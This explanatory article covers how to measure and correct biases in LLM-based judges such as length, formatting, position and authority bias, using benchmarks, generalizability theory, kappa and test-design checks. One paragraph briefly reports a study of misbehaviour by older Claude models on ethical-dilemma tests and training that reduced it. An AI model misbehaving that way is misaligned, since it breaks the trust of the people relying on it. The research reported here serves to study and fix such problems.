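None of these methods trained a model specifically to judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, did so with JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for 12 biases in judging, including length, position, confident tone, invented authority and majority opinion. Each test takes a pair of answers that people have compared and changes an irrelevant feature to favour the worse one, for example by adding citations to it. Bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong as a result.

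For training, the team created similar pairs from other questions and rewarded the judge for picking the better answer. They also trained a judge in the same way on ordinary pairs. These are the results for a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with the irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
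| Pairs designed around the 12 biases | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The training covered the same biases as the test, and Zhou and colleagues report no experiment that left some of them out of the training. The results therefore can't show whether, for example, training against length bias would reduce a judge's preference for confident answers. Sensitivity fell by 16 points, and ordinary practice at judging accounted for 6 of them.

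The closest thing to a test of transfer is a comparison between judges that output only a score. Training on answers designed around the 12 biases in the test helped much more than training on attractive but seriously flawed answers in general. The Qwen version had a sensitivity of 33.3% after ordinary training. Adding the general flawed answers, which came from an earlier project, lowered it to 29.6%, while adding the answers designed around the 12 biases lowered it to 14.4%.

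An unbiased judge should be equally accurate with and without the irrelevant feature, but the judge trained on the 12 biases was 5.3 points more accurate with it (last column of the table). It may have learned that citations or a confident tone are signs of a worse answer, since that was true in both the training and the test. The rewriting could also have made some bad answers easier to spot, though the other two judges did worse on the same pairs.

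If the judge did learn to mark such features down, it has replaced a bias in their favour with a bias against them. The sensitivity score can't detect this, because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong. To detect it, researchers could also add the feature to the better answer and check whether the judge still picks that answer.

### Shared cause or general caution?

When training weakens several biases at once, the simplest explanation may be that the model now gives all its marks closer to the middle of the scale. Suppose a model judging essays adds 1 point for padding and 0.6 for an invented citation, through two unrelated processes, and gives good essays 4 points more than poor ones. If training halves every difference, the bonuses shrink to 0.5 and 0.3, and someone who measured only the biases might conclude that training had repaired a common cause. But the gap between good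 and poor essays has also shrunk, to 2 points. Both biases are as large as before relative to that gap, and a padded essay would still beat an equally good one without padding in a direct comparison.

The results for correct suggestions look much like this kind of caution, because the models learned to give suggestions less weight without learning which ones to follow. Such caution would also explain why Chua and colleagues' fix did not reduce position bias, which doesn't involve suggestions. But it wouldn't explain why the two models in the October comparison were more easily swayed by arguments for wrong options after training on answers, since a model that gave all outside advice less weight should have been harder to sway.

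Training can also make people more cautious in general. Someone who has just finished a game about overconfidence may give less extreme answers to every question, including those she was right to be sure about. General caution is a less likely explanation for the result in Sellier and colleagues' business case, because the students had to choose between options and an analysis of their written work suggested that they had looked less for confirming evidence.

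Broader training sometimes transfers better than practice on cases like the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied misbehaviour by older Claude models. Training on cases similar to one of their tests improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas instead reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The study concerned conduct rather than biased judgement, but its result resembles Chua and colleagues' finding that varied wordings helped more than a single wording.

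A score on cases like those used in training can therefore be misleading, because the fix may not carry over to other tasks or may carry over in a harmful form. If the school trained its judge to stop rewarding padding in essays, the mathematics teacher would need to test it both on proofs with filler and on proofs whose extra steps are necessary. If the judge took marks off both, its bias towards length would have been replaced by a bias against it.

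## How can one test whether a bias carries over to a new task?

The most direct test is to repeat the original experiment on the new task. When the mathematics teacher takes over the school's essay judge, she can pad some proofs and see whether their marks rise. But the result may depend on which proofs she picks, how she pads them and which judge she uses. This procedure guards against the main mistakes:

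1. Write down the suspected mechanism and the result it predicts.
2. Make pairs of answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature.
3. Include answers that you know to be right or wrong.
4. Read a sample of the finished test items.
5. Run several judges on several tasks.
6. Compare the judges' verdicts with those of human raters.

### From a prediction to a set of proofs

Suppose the school thinks its judge favours longer essays because the judge can't check their content. If that's right, padding should help hard proofs, which the judge can't follow, much more than easy ones. If the judge treats length as a sign of effort, padding should help both about equally. The teacher needs to test both easy and hard proofs, and she should decide in advance which results would count against each explanation. If she knows how often the judge can't check a proof, she can use the transport formula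 to forecast the size of the bias.

She also needs proofs of known quality. She can take a valid proof, make a flawed copy by changing one step, and then pad both. These are invented marks out of 10:

| Proof | Plain | Padded | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9.0 | 9.2 | +0.2 |
| Flawed | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

If the teacher had tested only valid proofs, she would have found almost no length bias. By testing flawed proofs too, she found that padding narrows the score gap between valid and flawed proofs from 5 points to 3.7. She should also mark the plain versions several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

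A test for length bias should include some pairs in which the longer answer is better. *Judging the Judges* included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. On other pairs, where the extra length was mostly filler, three of the five favoured the longer answer, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). A judge can therefore recognise missing content and still overvalue filler, and a tester needs both kinds of pair to detect this.

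### When the test itself misleads

Faulty test items can create convincing evidence of a bias that doesn't exist. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a test of whether judges could tell correct answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 picked the correct answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 Turkish items and remained with 500. When a different model wrote the wrong Turkish answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, so the problem seemed to be how GLM reacted to one model's writing.

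The real cause was a setting in the program that limited judges to five tokens, enough to answer "A" or "B". The same limit applied to one of the models that wrote the wrong answers, so most of its answers stopped after about two words. Ballı read them and found that 81% were the start of a stock phrase such as "of course", and 12% were identical to the correct answer. After Ballı fixed the limit, GLM picked the correct answer every time, so the larger sample and the controlled experiment had only made a false result more convincing.

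Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any results. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Some faults are easier to find when a program creates each wrong answer by editing a correct one, for example by changing a number, because a second program can check that the two differ. In a trial with 50 sentences, this check found all 20 that Ballı's program was designed to leave unchanged.

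The short answers also distorted a test of formatting. Ballı showed the judges two copies of a correct answer, one with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful to the facts. The table shows how often each judge chose the copy with the bullet point.

| Judge | English, 1–2 words | Turkish, 1–2 words | Turkish, 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
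| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

When the answers were very short, the results looked similar in both languages, which suggested that the bias carried over from English to Turkish. But on longer answers, DeepSeek's preference reversed and GLM's became weaker.

Length may not be the only cause, since a different model wrote the longer answers. The two copies also appeared in the same order every time, so a judge that always picked the same position would score 0% or 100% even if bullet points had no effect on it. That could explain Gemini's results.

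Ballı calls this preference "style bias". *Judging the Judges* uses the same term but measures something different. It compared plain prose with answers that had headings, lists and bold text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured the formatted answers. A tester who relied on the shared name would think that the bias had reversed between two versions of Gemini, but the formatting and the question had also changed.

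*Judging the Judges* measured a position bias of at most 0.04 for any judge, but its test could also have missed a bias because it put the same answer in both positions. A judge can easily call identical answers a tie and still favour the first of two different answers. When the study compared real answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so order or noise changed at least a sixth of its verdicts.

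### How many tasks are enough?

A careful test on proofs can't show that a judge favours length in general, because the same judge might not favour it in lab reports. Educational testers have a similar problem, since a pupil who does well in one science experiment may do badly in the next. They use generalisability theory, which treats each score as a sample from all the tasks, raters and occasions that a tester could have chosen. They can then estimate how much tasks, raters and occasions each contribute to differences in scores.

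Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Xiaohong Gao applied generalizability theory to practical tests of science and mathematics in primary schools in 1993. The choice of tasks caused the most error, and the choice of rater caused much less. They concluded that measuring a child's ability reliably would take many tasks.

When researchers study bias in model judges, the judges take the place of the pupils. Ignoring noise, the share of the differences between judges' measured biases that reflects lasting differences between them is:

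coefficient = σ²_judge / (σ²_judge + σ²_judge×task / n_tasks)

- *σ²_judge* is the variance of the judges' average biases across all tasks.
- *σ²_judge×task* measures how much each judge's bias changes from task to task in its own way, beyond changes that affect every judge.
- *n_tasks* is the number of tasks in the test.

If the variances are 1 and 3, a test with one task has a coefficient of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and a test with nine has 1/(1 + 3/9) = 0.75. The one-task coefficient is also the expected correlation between the judges' biases on that task and on another. The nine-task average is a fairly good guide to which judges are most biased on average, but it is less useful for predicting their bias on a tenth task, with which its expected correlation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43.

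The coefficient describes ranking carry-over, so it can't show whether a particular judge is biased. If every judge gave padded work 5 extra points on every task, all of them would be biased, but the coefficient would be zero because the judges wouldn't differ.

A tester who claims that a particular judge is biased needs that judge's average bias across tasks and the standard error of that average. Suppose the bias has a variance of 3 between tasks and there is no other source of error. The standard error is √3, or about 1.7 points, with one task and √(3/9), or about 0.6 points, with nine. A bias of 2 points on one task would be weak evidence of a general bias, but an average of 2 points over nine tasks would be strong evidence.

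*Judging the Judges* has suitable data for a real example. It measured style bias on five kinds of question, as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for plain prose:

| Judge | Mathematics | Coding | Facts | Following instructions | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
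| GPT-4o | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

In these scores, the variance between judges is about 0.071, and the variance from judges changing differently from one kind of question to another is about 0.034. The coefficient is therefore 0.68 for one kind of question and 0.91 for all five. The judges that favoured formatting most on one kind of question usually did so on the others too.

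Much of this comes from GPT-4o, which has the lowest average by far. Without it, the coefficient for one kind of question falls to about 0.40. Noise has the opposite effect, because each score rests on only 20 verdicts and chance alone could produce most of the 0.034. The size of the bias carried over much less well than the ranking. The average across judges was 0.76 on factual questions and 0.06 on creative writing, so a tester who knew only the factual results would greatly overestimate style bias in judging stories.

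Zhu and colleagues also applied generalisability theory to model judges, but they studied leniency rather than the effect of an irrelevant feature. When one judge marked a single answer to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score, so adding questions would hardly have made the score more reliable. They analysed their two benchmarks separately, so they didn't estimate how much a judge's leniency changes from one to the other.

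### Comparing the judge with people

A preference for formatted answers might be reasonable if formatting makes answers easier to read. *Judging the Judges* checked this by asking two people to choose between the answers in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. This suggests that those four judges overvalue formatting, at least by human standards. However, one rater was the study's author, and the two raters agreed on only 53% of pairs, about as often as if they had guessed.

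Human raters can also disagree systematically. In *Jury Duty*, Joty (2026) collected ratings of images of food, fashion and architecture from groups in the United States and mainland China. Raters agreed well within each group, but on one question the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12. The test included images chosen to divide the groups, so disagreement on ordinary images may be smaller. Joty recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, because an average could represent neither group.

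High agreement with people can be misleading too. Suppose 90 of 100 proofs are valid and a judge passes all 100. It agrees with an expert 90% of the time without finding a single mistake. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that passes everything would agree with the expert on 90% of these proofs, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.

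In October, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google had recommended chance-corrected measures like this in guidance on auditing model judges. It also advises testers to repeat each judgement, use separate judges for separate criteria, and compare at least two models. These checks can reveal noise and disagreement, but two models that both favour long answers will agree with each other, so testers still need pairs of answers that differ only in length.

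### Finding biases nobody has listed

A tester can only build pairs for features she has thought of. *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes a way to find other features. The researchers start with cases where people and a model judge prefer different answers, and look for features that could explain the disagreement. They then add each feature to answers in cases where people and the judge had agreed, and check whether the judge's preference changes.

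The preprint used 1,830 cases in which the human raters were unanimous and the judge disagreed, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer in each of these ways changed the following share of verdicts, averaged across judges:

| Feature added | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
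| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

A change in the judge's verdict may not be a mistake. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list or focusing it on implementation could make it more useful, so a tester should check whether people's verdicts change too. This check can still miss a bias that people share with the judge.

*BiasScope* (2026) is more automated, using a second model to edit answers to trigger possible biases and then test the ones it finds. This could cover more features than a person would think of, but human disagreements with the judge are a better starting point for finding the biases that matter to users. The teacher could look for these disagreements by marking 100 proofs herself and rereading the ones where her marks differ most from the judge's. She would then need to test any pattern she notices on new pairs before treating it as a bias.

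### Corrections need their own test

A correction that works on one task can do harm on another. *Judging the Judges* compared an uncorrected baseline with eight corrections on three sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges gave the right verdict on two of those sets. On MT-Bench, a verdict was right if it matched the one people had given, and people had called 24% of pairs a tie. On LLMBar, one answer in each pair was clearly better, but the other was superficially appealing.

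| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 67% | 66% | 84% | 76% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 59% | 70% | 74% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 67% | 66% | 73% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 68% | 70% | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 68% | 71% | 80% | 79% | 81% |

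"Swap" means asking in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. "Combined" adds step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria. Swapping helped every judge a little on MT-Bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. As with the option to answer "equal", a tie can hide a disagreement without resolving it. Step-by-step reasoning without swapping was safer, since it matched or beat the baseline for every judge on both sets.

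The combined method produced more correct verdicts, but it also made four of the five judges more favourable to longer answers. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to 0.28. The experiments ran in 2025 on models that were current then, so newer models could respond differently.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested another remedy, in which a second model reads the judge's reasoning before giving the final verdict. As the second model, GPT-4o was best at correcting for majority opinion, claimed authority and distracting text, while GLM-5 was best at correcting for sycophancy. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several biases well when it judged alone but was poor at correcting the biased reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B. A tester therefore can't choose a second model by how unbiased it is as a judge, and has to try the two models together on the new task.

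### When to label new work instead

A small sample from the new task is often more informative than a long record of results from old tasks. In the earlier example, where a judge's bias varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, forecasting the bias on a tenth task from results on nine others gave a typical error of about 6.3 points. The teacher could instead show the judge pairs of equally good proofs, one of them padded, and count how often the judge picks the padded one. If that happens about half the time, the standard error after *n* pairs is about 50/√*n* percentage points. About 63 pairs would match the forecast from nine old tasks, and 400 would reduce the error to 2.5 points.

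The old results can still help when the new sample is small. If the forecast is 8 points and 100 new pairs show a bias of 14, with a standard error of 5, the teacher can weight each figure by one over its squared error. This gives

(8/40 + 14/25) / (1/40 + 1/25) ≈ 11.7 points

with an error of about 3.9 points, smaller than that of either figure alone. This works only if the new task resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other. If essays are the only work the school has tested, it can't estimate how much the bias varies between tasks, and the teacher should rely on her own sample.

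The padding test needs few human labels, because the teacher already knows that the two proofs are equally good. She needs more when she can't change the feature without changing the answer. To test for self-preference, for example, she has to correct for answer quality, which people have to score. Human labels from the new task are also the best way to check whether the judge's marks are right overall, since a judge can pass every test for a known bias and still miss errors in proofs.

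In a project by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, fourteen models gave feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged whether the feedback was valid. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a correction based on human labels for five models' feedback cut the largest error to 1.2%, about half the largest error of the best method for combining several judges' verdicts. The labelling took about 200 hours, so it would make sense for a judge that will mark thousands of pieces of work but not for one that will mark a single class's work.

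Labels are of little use when human experts can't judge the work reliably either, as with forecasts of next year's floods. The tester can still check whether an irrelevant detail changes the forecast, because that doesn't require knowing the outcome. To find out whether the forecasts are too high or too low, she could ask about floods in past years that came after the model's training data ends, as long as she keeps the outcomes out of its prompt.
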